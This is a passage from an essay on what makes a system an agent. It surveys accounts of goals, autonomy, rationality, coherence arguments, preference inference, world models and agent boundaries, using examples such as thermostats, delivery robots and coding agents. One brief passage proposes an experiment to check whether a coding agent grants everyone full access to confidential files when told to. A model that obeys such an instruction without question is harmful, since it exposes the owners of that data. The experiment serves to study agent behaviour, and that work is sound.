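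The robot is autonomous if it has motivations, such as achievement, hunger and self-preservation. When its power runs low, hunger leads it to generate the goal of recharging, which it pursues before moving on to the next tyre. Luck and d'Inverno need motivations to avoid a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, there would be no first source of goals, so some agents must generate their own. The cup is therefore an agent only if it serves someone who is already an agent for a different reason, as the customer is because of how people select what they do.

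Franklin would not count the cup as an agent, because *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (1997) distinguishes actors from instruments. A hammer changes the world when it hits a nail, but the carpenter is the one who acts. Likewise, the user acts when a program produces payroll cheques or an expert system like MYCIN gives advice. For Franklin, a thermostat does act, because it has its own drive to keep the temperature within a range.

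### An agent that does what George says

Calling the thermostat's drive its own may seem odd, since a manufacturer put it there. Franklin and Graesser's agent whose only drive is to do what George says is a harder case, because even the details of what it does come from George.

Suppose George wants the window shut. The agent consults George, who tells it to shut the window, and it does. Franklin and Graesser attribute both the consulting and the shutting to the same drive. Having the window shut is George's goal, and the agent adopts it only because George said so. If George changes his mind, the agent will open the window again. But George did not give the agent its drive to obey by ordering it to obey, because an order has no effect on a system that doesn't already follow orders.

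A radio-controlled car also does what George tells it, through a handset. But the car sits still when George puts the handset down, whereas the agent consults George on its own initiative. It might do this even if George got nothing out of it, for example if he wanted a quiet afternoon and found it a nuisance to be asked for instructions every few minutes.

The "its own agenda" condition may be too easy to satisfy if a drive to obey George counts, since the payroll program might then have a drive to obey the payroll department. Franklin suggests an answer when he says that to state a thermostat's drive is to describe a causal mechanism inside it. The thermostat's drive is implicit in its wiring, but drives can also be written out explicitly. Virtual Mattie, a clerical program that Franklin was helping to develop, had about six of these, including one to get seminar announcements out on time.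 So a drive is a system's own if it is part of the mechanism that produces the system's actions, whoever put it there. The payroll program has a mechanism for calculating pay, but nothing in it checks whether the staff have received their money or tries again if they haven't.

A coding agent is rather like George's agent. Its training gave it a general tendency to do what users ask, and each user then supplies a particular goal.

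### Norms that come from the system itself

Some philosophers would deny that George's agent or the thermostat has goals of its own in any sense that matters. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) bases its model of an agent on living cells and sets three conditions for agency.

One proposed condition for agency is *individuality*: an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to define that boundary. Otherwise the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

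*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is the source of its activity. This does not require it to supply all the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the agent's state *S* and the environment's state *E* with a pair of equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*Q* stands for the conditions under which the two interact. So far neither side is special, because each affects the other. But at certain times an agent can also change one of those conditions, *p*, through its own state:

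Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in almost the same way as someone who falls off it, but the diver's muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to being in free fall.

Their remaining condition, *normativity*, is that the agent regulates its activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors aren't directed at anything, so they are not actions. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It constantly rebuilds itself and its membrane, it controls its own swimming, and it will die if it doesn't find enough food. Finding food is therefore good for the bacterium by a standard that follows from its own organisation.

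Barandiaran and colleagues refuse to treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms "imposed from outside". They do not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat fails this test because a householder chose its 20 degrees, and the device would last just as long if it kept the house at 15. It probably fails on individuality as well, because, as Tomczyk points out, designers always set the boundaries of artificial systems, and a thermostat's manufacturer decided what went inside the case.

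Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes that sustain one another and would run down if separated. A bacterium's chemistry, for example, soon stops if its membrane breaks. Giving the thermostat a stake in the outcome, such as a battery that would fail if the house got cold, would not meet this requirement, because its sensor and switch could be stored apart for years and still work when reassembled.

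Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive, and suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves in a similar way. They also accept that social norms can originate outside an individual, who then internalises them and is affected by success or failure. Someone who learned to queue from their parents still has a norm of their own, and may feel ashamed of pushing in. The 20-degree target must therefore fail to be the thermostat's own norm because nothing about the thermostat depends on meeting it, not because the target came from outside.

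In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to language models. They argue that a model is not produced or even directly affected by its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and is not the sustained source of its interaction with the environment. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". A scaffold helps with the last of these problems, since a coding agent can keep working for many turns after a single request. It does little about the others, because people still build the model and keep its computers running. Gardner and Baulin make a similar distinction, calling systems based on language models "agentic" and reserving "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, all of which are currently biological.

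### Whether anything is up to the system

One can doubt that present systems are agents without requiring agents to maintain themselves. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require neither life nor consciousness for agency. They borrow from the philosopher Helen Steward the idea that agents are things that something can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. It is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores, or to AlphaFold whether it predicts the shapes of proteins.

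Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, counting "mother nature" as one metaphorically, so a system can be an agent even if people gave it its first goals. Agents differ from other autonomous systems in that they develop further goals from their own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey wants food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then try to crack open objects that it has never seen another monkey try. A monkey with a different history would have formed different goals.

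By this standard, single-celled organisms are not agents, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are rather than on what each has learned. This excludes the bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues use as their clearest example of an agent. Both groups deny that a thermostat is an agent, but they disagree about what it lacks.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that systems based on language models were not yet agents, since people prepared them for particular tasks and prescribed what they should learn. But they thought one could make a case for calling some characters agents in a simulated town run by a language model. These characters' memories shaped their plans, and their actions gave them new memories. A coding agent that keeps notes from one project to the next has some of the same features. If it learned from its notes that a piece of borrowed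 code kept breaking, and set out unasked to replace that code, it would have formed a goal from its own history.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) raises an objection about origins. The paper concerns moral responsibility, which it ties to a kind of agency that can bear commitments. It argues that a language model's apparent intentionality (the way its outputs seem to be *about* something) is derived, not intrinsic, and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments.

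Functionalists reply to such objections that a state of mind is identified by its causes and effects, not by its history or what it is made of. On this view, a goal's origin makes no difference to the behaviour it explains. A programmer might give one gardening robot a rule for keeping the soil moist, while a second robot learns the same rule by trial and error. If their policies are identical, both will go round a fallen branch to reach a dry flower bed, and a person predicting what they do next can ignore how each got its rule. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) makes the related point that artificial agents can act even if their agency is parasitic on human agency.

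The reply is convincing if the purpose of calling something an agent is to predict its behaviour. It is less convincing if the purpose is to assign responsibility, because if one of the robots floods the neighbour's cellar, it matters a good deal whether a programmer wrote the rule that made it do so.

A functionalist can accept van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's main point, that the ability to form new goals changes behaviour. A robot with that ability might start collecting rainwater after a dry summer. This is a reason to regard it as a more capable agent, but it doesn't show that a robot without the ability is not an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that one should look at a system's mechanism as well as its behaviour. A functionalist can agree with that but has to reject their requirement itself, and will look for whatever selects the system's actions, which need not be what keeps the system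 in existence.

### Origin, location and control

Much of this disagreement comes from treating several facts about a goal as one. A goal's *origin* is whoever or whatever first produced it. Its *location* is where it is held, such as a person's mind, a dial or a model's prompt. A goal has *control* if the system would behave differently if the goal were different.

The temperature a thermostat maintains can differ from the one its user wants. If the householder sets the dial to 20 degrees and later decides that 18 would be better but doesn't change it, the thermostat goes on heating the house to 20. If a child then turns the dial to 25, the thermostat heats the house to 25, though nobody wants that. The original setting came from the householder's wishes, but only the setting controls the heating.

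| Goal | Origin | Location | Control over the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacup's: store tea | The customer | The customer's mind | No |
| The thermostat's: 20 degrees | The householder | The dial | Yes |
| The payroll program's: staff receive their pay on time | The employer | The employer's mind | No |
| George's agent's: do what George says | Its designer | The agent's own mechanism | Yes |
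| The coding agent's: make the failing test pass | The user | The prompt | Yes |

The dispute over the cup is about location and control. Luck and d'Inverno let a goal in the customer's mind make the cup an agent, while Franklin requires a drive that works inside the system. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is about where goals come from, which also matters for assigning blame. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil care about the origin of later goals but not of the first ones. Barandiaran and colleagues seem at first to care about origin too, but their concession about social norms suggests that they instead require success or failure to affect the system.

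Whether a design objective belongs to an agent-level or a system-level property depends on whether it helps control the agent's behaviour. An employer may want a payroll program to pay staff on time, but that objective does not control what the program does when a bank rejects a payment. Meeting it is a system-level property. The thermostat's designer also had an objective, and built it into a mechanism that compares the temperature with the dial. That objective now helps select the thermostat's behaviour, so it belongs to an agent-level property. A designer can also build in a goal of serving somebody, as with George's agent, and the agent can pursue that goal whether or not anyone benefits.

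An experimenter could apply the same test to the agent with the confidential files by keeping the instruction to give everyone full access but telling the agent that the files are public brochures. An agent trying to protect confidential information would give everyone access to the brochures but question the instruction when the files are confidential. If the agent gives access in both cases without hesitation, the instruction is controlling its behaviour, and only the user has the goal of protecting the files.

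## Rationality as a criterion

Two systems can share a goal and differ in how well they choose between ways of reaching it. Rationality concerns that difference. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a rational agent selects the action that it should expect to do best by its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and any knowledge built into it. In symbols, the rational action is the *a* that maximises

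Σ over *o* of P(*o* | *a*, *h*, *K*) × *V*(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *h* is the history of what the agent has perceived and done, *K* is its built-in knowledge, and *V*(*o*) is the performance measure's score for *o*. The sum includes every outcome because, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, a good rule should not consider only the best, worst or most likely outcome, and should give more weight to more likely outcomes.

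Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road or a side street. The main road always takes 15 minutes. The side street takes 10 minutes, or 30 if a lorry is blocking it, which happens on 20% of days. The robot cannot tell in advance which kind of day it is. If the aim is to keep journeys short, the expected time by the side street is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes

so the side street is the rational choice. On a day when a lorry is in the way, the robot arrives 15 minutes later than it would have by the main road. It still chose rationally, because nothing it knew set that day apart from the others.

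Now suppose the company counts only whether a parcel arrives within 20 minutes. The main road always meets that target and the side street meets it 80% of the time, so the main road becomes the rational choice, although the robot and its knowledge haven't changed. The definition doesn't favour either measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls expected utility theory a minimal account of rationality because it leaves aside which values are appropriate.

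The rational choice depends on what the robot knows as much as on the measure. On the original measure, the main road is better once the chance of a lorry exceeds 25%, so news of building work on the side street could change the robot's choice. It can also be rational to seek such news. A robot that found out each morning whether the street was clear would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 minutes, so it should be willing to spend up to 3 minutes finding out.

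### Rational and successful

In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Allen Newell proposed describing a system by its goals and knowledge alone, and leaving its data structures and programs to a lower "symbol level". He predicted behaviour from this description using a principle of rationality, under which an agent that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals will select that action. For example, one delivery robot might store its map as a table and another in a neural network. If both know that the main road has closed, and both aim to reach the customer, we can predict that both will take the side street.

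As stated, Newell's principle doesn't settle the choice between 14 and 15 minutes, because the robot knows only how likely each result is. The principle also assumes that the robot is rational, so if the robot drives up to the closed road, someone using the principle has to conclude that it didn't know about the closure, that it had some other goal, or that the description no longer applies.

*Formalizing Properties of Agents* (Goodwin, 1993) gives separate formal definitions of "successful" and "rational" agents. An agent is successful if, from every starting condition in its task, what actually happens includes one of the ways of accomplishing the task. An outside observer can check this. Rationality applies only to agents that have an internal model of the world and use it to simulate their plans. Such an agent is rational if it adopts a revised plan only when it predicts that the new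 plan will succeed in every condition in which it expected the old one to succeed.

An agent can be rational even if its model is badly wrong. For example, a robot may be rational to head for a demolished bridge that its map still shows. Goodwin calls an agent "sound" if it is rational and also has correct models of its sensors and of how the world works. Even a sound agent can fail, because its motors may be too weak or it may find the right plan after the deadline. An agent can also be successful without being rational in this sense. Goodwin counts thermostats as agents, and a thermostat that keeps a room between 20 and 22 degrees is successful even though it has no plans to revise.

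Goodwin then considered tasks where some results are better than others. For these, a rational agent changes plan only if, in every starting condition, the worst result it predicts for the new plan is at least as good as the worst for the old one. Under this rule, our robot could switch from the side street, which takes 30 minutes at worst, to the main road, which takes 15 at worst, but it could not switch back. Goodwin meant the rule as a stopgap, to be replaced by expected utility once probabilities were available.

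Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, found both ideas in the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. The book first describes the right action as the one that will make the agent most successful, and brings in percepts and knowledge only when it defines an "ideal" rational agent. Barnard and Simon therefore separate rational agents from rational acts. A robot that tosses a coin and happens to take the side street on a clear day has done what worked best, but its way of choosing does not explain its success.

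For defining agents, how a system chooses matters more than whether it succeeds. Success depends partly on where the lorry is, so as a criterion it has the same weakness as problem solving. But choosing well does not by itself make a system an agent. Excel's Solver finds the most profitable way to divide an advertising budget, and nobody could choose better from the same figures. It then stops, without placing an advertisement or learning how sales went. Rationality can at most help to pick out agents from among systems that act.

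### Any behaviour maximises something

Many people regard maximising expected utility as the mark of a rational agent because of coherence arguments. Suppose a robot prefers route B to route A, C to B, and A to C, and will give up 1% of its battery charge for each change. If it starts on A, it switches to B, then to C, then back to A, and loses 3% of its charge for no gain. This strategy is *dominated*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. Agents that maximise expected utility avoid such losses.

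The main objection to rationality as a criterion is that everything maximises some utility function. Take a heater that is stuck on. Give the outcome "heater on" a utility of 1 and "heater off" a utility of 0, and the heater is perfectly rational. The same trick works for any policy π:

*U*(history) = 1 if every action in the history is one that π would take, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π always gets a utility of 1, the most any policy could get, so a robot that only twitches is an ideal maximiser of twitching.

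In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues against the idea that very capable AI systems must be goal-directed because they will be coherent. He points out that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this, noting that whatever a system has done, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others.

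In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah, arguing that coherence might push systems towards goal-directed behaviour even if it doesn't guarantee it. This seems right in cases like the robot whose preferences make it drain its batteries going round in circles, since an engineer who noticed would change those preferences. But the engineer already wants deliveries made and judges the robot by that outcome. Without some such standard, a twitching robot is under no pressure to change.

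Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered a related problem in 2000 when they tried to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward fits the behaviour of the stuck heater and the world chess champion equally well.

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered agents that make mistakes, to find out whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. They described a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes any biases. The pair fits the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

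Many combinations of goal and skill can explain the same behaviour. A parent who loses at draughts to a six-year-old may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Watching the parent play against adults would help in practice, but only if we assume that the parent wants to beat adults or plays equally well against everyone. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that even knowing the parent's move in every possible position, which is the parent's policy π, would not rule out any reward function. Their one-line proof is that for any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π.

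The simplest explanation may not be the right one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since any pair is enough to work out the policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Some silly pairs come close to that limit, such as a planner that ignores rewards combined with a reward of zero, or a planner that always takes the most rewarding action combined with a reward for doing whatever π does. A sensible account of the parent is longer because it has to specify which moves were mistakes.

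Simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Negating the reward and replacing the planner with one that seeks the worst result instead of the best leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. For the same reason, a heater that always did the wrong thing could get the maximum score for goal-directedness. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply. They add that people probably share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

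### Limits on what a system may value

The trick with the stuck heater depends on being free to choose any utility function. One reply is to allow only utility functions over what happens in the environment, such as the temperature of the room. This excludes "heater on", which is about the system's own action. But the heater could still be assigned a utility function that favors the hottest possible room. Replacing its heating element with a cooling unit would not rule this out, because the heater, like the thermostat, couldn't detect the change, and rationality depends only on what an agent has perceived and knows. A utility function that gives every temperature the same value would also fit the heater, so the reply must also require that the system prefer some outcomes to others.

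The restriction also excludes too much. For example, a dancer cares about the steps themselves, and someone who has promised to come home by the same road cares about the route as well as getting home.

Another reply is that describing a system as a maximiser should make its behaviour simpler to describe. For example, a robot in a city might always take a shortest path to whichever junction it is sent to. The city has 1,000 junctions, with four roads of equal length out of each. A table of the robot's behaviour needs a direction for every pair of current junction and destination. That is about a million entries, each using two bits to pick one of four roads, so the table takes about 2 million bits. A map needs only 4,000 roads, with 10 bits each to identify the junction at the far end. The description in terms of a goal therefore takes 40,000 bits plus a short instruction to take a shortest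 path, which makes it about fifty times shorter than the table. For the stuck heater, a description in terms of a goal would be longer than "always on".

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes a similar point. It accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour, which depends on when it is worthwhile to model something as a maximiser.

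Mindermann and Armstrong's result limits what simplicity can establish. The shortest description of the city robot contains a search for short paths, but we could also describe the robot as a planner that wants long journeys and always picks the route it wants least. Simplicity therefore gives a reason to treat the robot differently from the heater, since the robot's behaviour is organised around destinations, but saying that the robot wants to reach them takes a further assumption. This matters a great deal for learning a person's preferences, but less for deciding whether something is an agent.

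### Irrational agents and limited ones

If every behaviour counts as rational, or if an agent has to be perfectly rational, there can be no irrational agents. Yet people act against their own aims every day, and we still consider them agents.

Suppose a lorry blocks the side street on Monday, and the delivery robot takes the main road for the rest of the week. According to its records, the chance of a lorry is still 20%, so it expects to lose a minute a day by taking the main road. The robot is irrational about this one choice, but it still steers round pedestrians, recharges in time and finds the right door. We can call the detour a mistake because it goes against the robot's records and aim. A parked car has neither, so it isn't making a mistake when it doesn't take the side street.

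Barnard and Simon make a similar allowance for goals. In the narrower of their two senses, an agent needs the capacity to act towards a goal but need not use it in every action. Applied to rationality, this requires only that an agent choose well often enough for its bad choices to stand out as mistakes. Nobody has said how often that is, which is roughly Schuett's complaint about using rationality in legal definitions.

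Some apparent mistakes are sensible once we allow for an agent's limits. Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s onwards that real decision-makers lack the time, information and computing power to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. He called choice under such limits *bounded rationality*. Suppose our robot can look for better routes before leaving, but every minute of searching delays its departure by a minute. One minute of searching cuts the expected journey from 14 minutes to 12, and a second minute cuts it to 11.5. The expected total time is 14 minutes with no search, 13 with one minute and 13.5 with two. The robot should stop after one minute, even though it has reason to think a better route exists.

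Mindermann and Armstrong discuss research that tries to explain human biases as the best use of limited computation or as habits that suited our ancestors' surroundings. They think this approach could work in theory for many biases but would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, an assumption they reject.

Bounded rationality can exclude as few systems as an unrestricted utility function does. A heater that is stuck on counts as boundedly rational if being unable to turn off is treated as one of its limits. To avoid this, the criterion must use only limits that can be measured separately, such as memory or time, and that leave the system at least two possible actions.

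### What competence reveals about knowledge

The definition of rational choice assumes that an agent knows something about the consequences of its actions. In some cases, the world-model theorem by Richens and colleagues can be used to prove that an agent has this knowledge. The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent at many different goals, not that it has coherent preferences or is rational in any other sense.

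The delivery robot can illustrate the proof's either–or goals. Suppose its goal is either to turn left now, then try the side street ten times and find it blocked at most *r* times, or to turn right now, then try it ten times and find it blocked more than *r* times. The robot cannot influence the lorries, so the best it can do is pick the more likely alternative. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of meeting a lorry, the chance of at most one blockage in ten attempts is about 38%, and the chance of at most two is about 68%. A robot that always picks the more likely alternative will therefore turn right when *r* is 1 and left when *r* is 2. Anyone who sees this switch can work out, without visiting the street, that the chance of a lorry is between about 16% and 26%. The range would be narrower with more attempts and wider with a less competent robot.

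Besides the conditions on the environment described earlier, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that it never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* drops the assumption about random choice, as long as the agent's chance of success is always more than half the best possible. Such an agent's choices still reveal what it knows, even if they are partly random. For example, if its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, it has to favour the likelier of two alternatives once that alternative's chance exceeds about 56%.

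Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke their main assumption. They trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The model they recovered still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Earlier results were weaker. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts *as if* they had particular beliefs and a utility function, but those beliefs need not match the real environment. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to a system that acts purely at random. They also criticise a well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, often summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. A "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense could be a policy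 that does the same thing in every state, as the stuck heater does.

The world-model theorem avoids this problem because an agent that ignored how its environment worked could not succeed at so many different goals. The theorem does not establish whether the agent uses the information in its policy to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An agent might also know a great deal but plan badly, and the method could then miss some of its knowledge.

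Of the five test cases, the theorem is most relevant to the coding agent, which accepts new goals in words. But a software project doesn't have a fixed, finite set of visible states, so the agent's success is only informal evidence that it has an accurate model. The thermostat and the Go-playing network each have one kind of task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even if the network chooses excellent moves, we can't tell from its play alone whether it predicts its opponent's replies or has learned which moves suit which positions.

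### Beliefs and desires in AI systems

Rational choice needs something that works as a belief and something that works as a desire. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as either representations of a state to be achieved or rankings of possible states. Given these definitions, List thinks we have good reasons to credit many AI systems with both.

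The definitions are broad enough to cover a thermostat, whose temperature reading represents what the room is like and whose dial represents a state to be achieved. List's argument also relies on whether we need beliefs and desires to explain what a system does. "It was below 20, so the heating came on" completely explains what the thermostat does. Nobody could explain why a coding agent edited one file and not another by listing the calculations inside its model, but "it thought the bug was in that file" might explain it. List draws on Dennett's intentional stance, but treats our need for such explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one.

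Rationality is difficult to assess in language models because they may give inconsistent answers when people word a question differently. A coding agent might call a function safe when asked "Is this safe?" and then list three dangers when asked "What could go wrong here?" If it has no stable belief about the function, it is hard to say what would be rational for it to do "given what it knows". Critics conclude that such models only produce text that statistically fits the prompt.

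List answers with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Language models are trained to predict text, and an accurate picture of the world might help them do that, just as it helps a person work out how to get from Prague to Toronto. Whether a given model has such a picture is then largely an empirical question. List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models' internal activity encoded where places are and when events happened, and that this encoding held up when the prompts varied.

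Gurnee and Tegmark's finding supports stable representation better than it supports belief. A model could encode the position of Prague without that affecting what it does, and Richens and colleagues distinguish representing the present state of things from predicting the effects of an action. List's account of control suggests checking whether a mental state causes the agent's actions. On this account, a mental state causes an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. A coding agent's belief about where a project keeps its tests could meet this condition. The agent would have to open whichever folder the project's notes list as the location of the tests, and open a different one if the notes listed a different location, however the user words the request.

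## What the environment contributes, and where the agent ends

An agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its policy. Many definitions require an agent to be situated in an environment. Franklin and Graesser add that "systems are agents or not with respect to some environment", so a system can stop being an agent when its surroundings change. Their example is a robot with only visual sensors, which they say is not an agent in the dark.

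This conflicts with the assumption, made in the argument about removing the beneficiary, that an agent remains an agent as long as it selects its actions in the same way. The robot's policy is the same in the dark, and it will steer round the furniture again when someone turns on the light.

One could reply that the robot has lost only the chance to exercise its agency, just as people can still swim after they leave the pool. This seems the better description of a short power cut, but the reply needs some limit on which environments count. As Franklin and Graesser point out, Russell and Norvig's definition requires only that there be some environment in which the system senses and acts, and one can imagine such an environment for almost anything. For example, the payroll program's output would affect its later input in a firm where staff chose next month's hours after reading this month's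 payslip.

A sensible compromise is to state which environments one has in mind. The robot is an agent in lit rooms, and in a dark room it is still a robot that would act as an agent if the room were lit. Darkness matters because it cuts the robot off from information that its policy uses. The death of an owner who never gave the robot instructions removes no such information, so the argument about the beneficiary still holds.

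Darkness might not stop the robot, because a black image is still an observation. If the robot retraced its path whenever the image had been black for a minute, it would often get back into the light, and it would be odd to deny that it was an agent while doing so. The robot is helpless only if the image stays black whatever it does, because it then learns nothing about the results of its actions.

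Whether a system is situated also depends on how people connect it to the world. If engineers had connected MYCIN to laboratory instruments and a drug pump instead of a keyboard, and rerun it after every new result, it would have been situated with the same rules. Being situated is therefore a relation between a system and its surroundings, like providing a service, except that nobody has to benefit.

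### The ant on the beach

A system's surroundings can also make it look cleverer than it is. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon (1981) describes an ant walking home across a beach. He sketches its path, which is irregular but has some sense of direction, and shows the sketch to a friend without a label. The friend might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, a boat sailing upwind among islands, or a student's search for a proof in geometry.

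The ant knows roughly where home is but cannot see far ahead, so it deals with obstacles as it reaches them. Simon concludes that the complexity of the path comes from the surface of the beach, not from the ant, and that a machine with a few simple rules might leave a similar track. Suppose the machine walks towards home and, when it meets an obstacle, follows the obstacle's edge to the right until the way is clear. It would walk straight across a bare beach but make thirty detours if thirty pebbles were in its way, and someone who saw only the track might think the machine had planned a route. The rules can be stated in one sentence, and almost everything else in a description of the track would be about the pebbles.

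On a different beach, this machine would behave differently from a planner. If a long curved wall stood in its way, with the hollow side facing it, the machine would walk into the hollow and have to follow the wall all the way out again. A planner with a map would go round the outside from the start. Simon remarks that it is easy to trap the ant into deep detours like this.

Simon's point is about complexity, but the appearance of purpose can mislead in the same way. A stream crossing the beach winds round stones to the sea, and its track on paper might look as purposeful as that of the ant, which really is heading home. If the beach sloped the other way, the stream would run inland, but the ant would still go home.

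Someone reading a coding agent's log can make the same mistake. A program that only ever fixes the first error the tests report, then runs the tests again, might take forty varied steps in a project with many different errors but only one in a project with a single error. The reader would want to see the program work on several projects before crediting it with a strategy.

### Adding a second agent

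An environment can contain other agents, and Huhns and Singh base a test on this in their 1997 magazine column *The Agent Test*. They suggest imagining that a second program of the same type joins the first. If the first program is an agent, the system should "change substantively". A slowdown from sharing a processor is not enough. The programs have to adjust to each other, although they need not communicate. The second program may have different goals or knowledge, but it must have the same design.

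One system that passes is the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, in which several programs each watch an area for moving vehicles. Adding a program changes what the others do, because it helps to confirm or reject the tracks they have proposed. Some programs that find web documents for a user fail, because two of them would do exactly the same work and give the user two copies of everything. Huhns and Singh also fail spreadsheets and other programs that just act on behalf of a user, though they note that acting on a user's behalf is a common definition of an agent.

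A longer paper, *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, makes the test more exact. A *configuration* is an environment together with the programs running in it, and its *generated set* contains every history of the environment that could result. The tester chooses something that matters to the problem, such as the list of suspected vehicles, and compares what can happen to it when one copy of the program is running and when two are. The program passes if the two cases differ in a way that changing the environment alone could not have caused.

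Two thermostats in one room, each with its own heater, show why that condition matters. Each switches off sooner than it would alone, because the other's heater also warms the room. But a log fire would have the same effect, so the thermostats fail. A payroll program fails too, because a second one would just pay everyone twice. Two coding agents in one project might pass if each read the record of recent changes and left alone whatever the other was working on. Without that record, they might overwrite each other's edits, which Huhns and Singh would count as mere interference.

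The condition is hard to apply strictly, because each program is part of the other's environment. If someone replaced the second coding agent with a recording of its messages, the first would adjust in the same way. Huhns and Singh therefore have to assume that the environment cannot fake the existence of other agents.

A bigger problem is that an agent may ignore other agents. Suppose a gardening robot treats a second robot as an obstacle to steer around. It fails the test, yet it still finds dry flower beds and returns to its charger in time. Huhns and Singh call their test a filter and do not insist that every agent pass it, but they also write that a program that behaves no differently "is not an agent". The position that the test is a filter is more cautious and easier to defend, because the test detects whether a system responds to others like itself. Many agents do this, but some have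 no reason to.

### Finding the boundary

The test also requires that one can already tell the supposed agent from its environment. Most work on agents assumes this, but Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to the assumption in *Open Ended Intelligence*. In the usual picture, the agent has a well-defined boundary from the start, which already determines how it can interact with its surroundings. This leaves out how such boundaries form, which can happen gradually. For example, when friends help out at a new business and slowly become its staff, there may be no particular day on which they become part of it.

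In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl tries to find the boundary between agent and environment instead of assuming it. He defines an agent as a distinguished entity within a strictly larger system. One has to know which entities there are before asking whether an entity perceives, acts and pursues goals. Biehl looks for these entities in simple artificial worlds, where the same laws hold everywhere and are defined without reference to agents.

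One such world is the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells. At each step, the same rule determines every cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its neighbours. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels across the grid. After several steps it occupies none of the cells where it began, yet people still call it the same glider, so a fixed set of cells cannot define it. Living things also replace their molecules. Biehl therefore treats entities as patterns spread over space and time.

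Most patterns are just scattered cells that have nothing to do with one another. To exclude these, Biehl proposes that every part of an entity should make the rest of it more probable. For a pattern *x* divided into parts, the measure is

log₂ [ P(*x*) ÷ (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …) ]

The pattern counts as an entity only if the measure is above zero for every way of dividing it. Suppose two cells are each black half the time, and both are black 40% of the time. If they were independent, both would be black only 25% of the time. The measure is log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.68, so the two black cells form an entity. Now suppose a third cell is also black half the time but is unconnected to the others. All three are black 20% of the time, and dividing the pattern into the pair and the third cell gives log₂(0.2 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5)) = 0. The three cells are therefore not an entity, and the boundary goes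 around the pair.

This method finds only candidates for agents, since, as Biehl notes, soap bubbles also have parts that make one another more probable. The thesis defines perception and action for such entities but not goal-directedness, and the calculation is not feasible for large systems without heavy approximation. Still, the thesis shows that a boundary can depend on how the world behaves, and not just on what somebody finds convenient.

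### How the boundary affects what is rational

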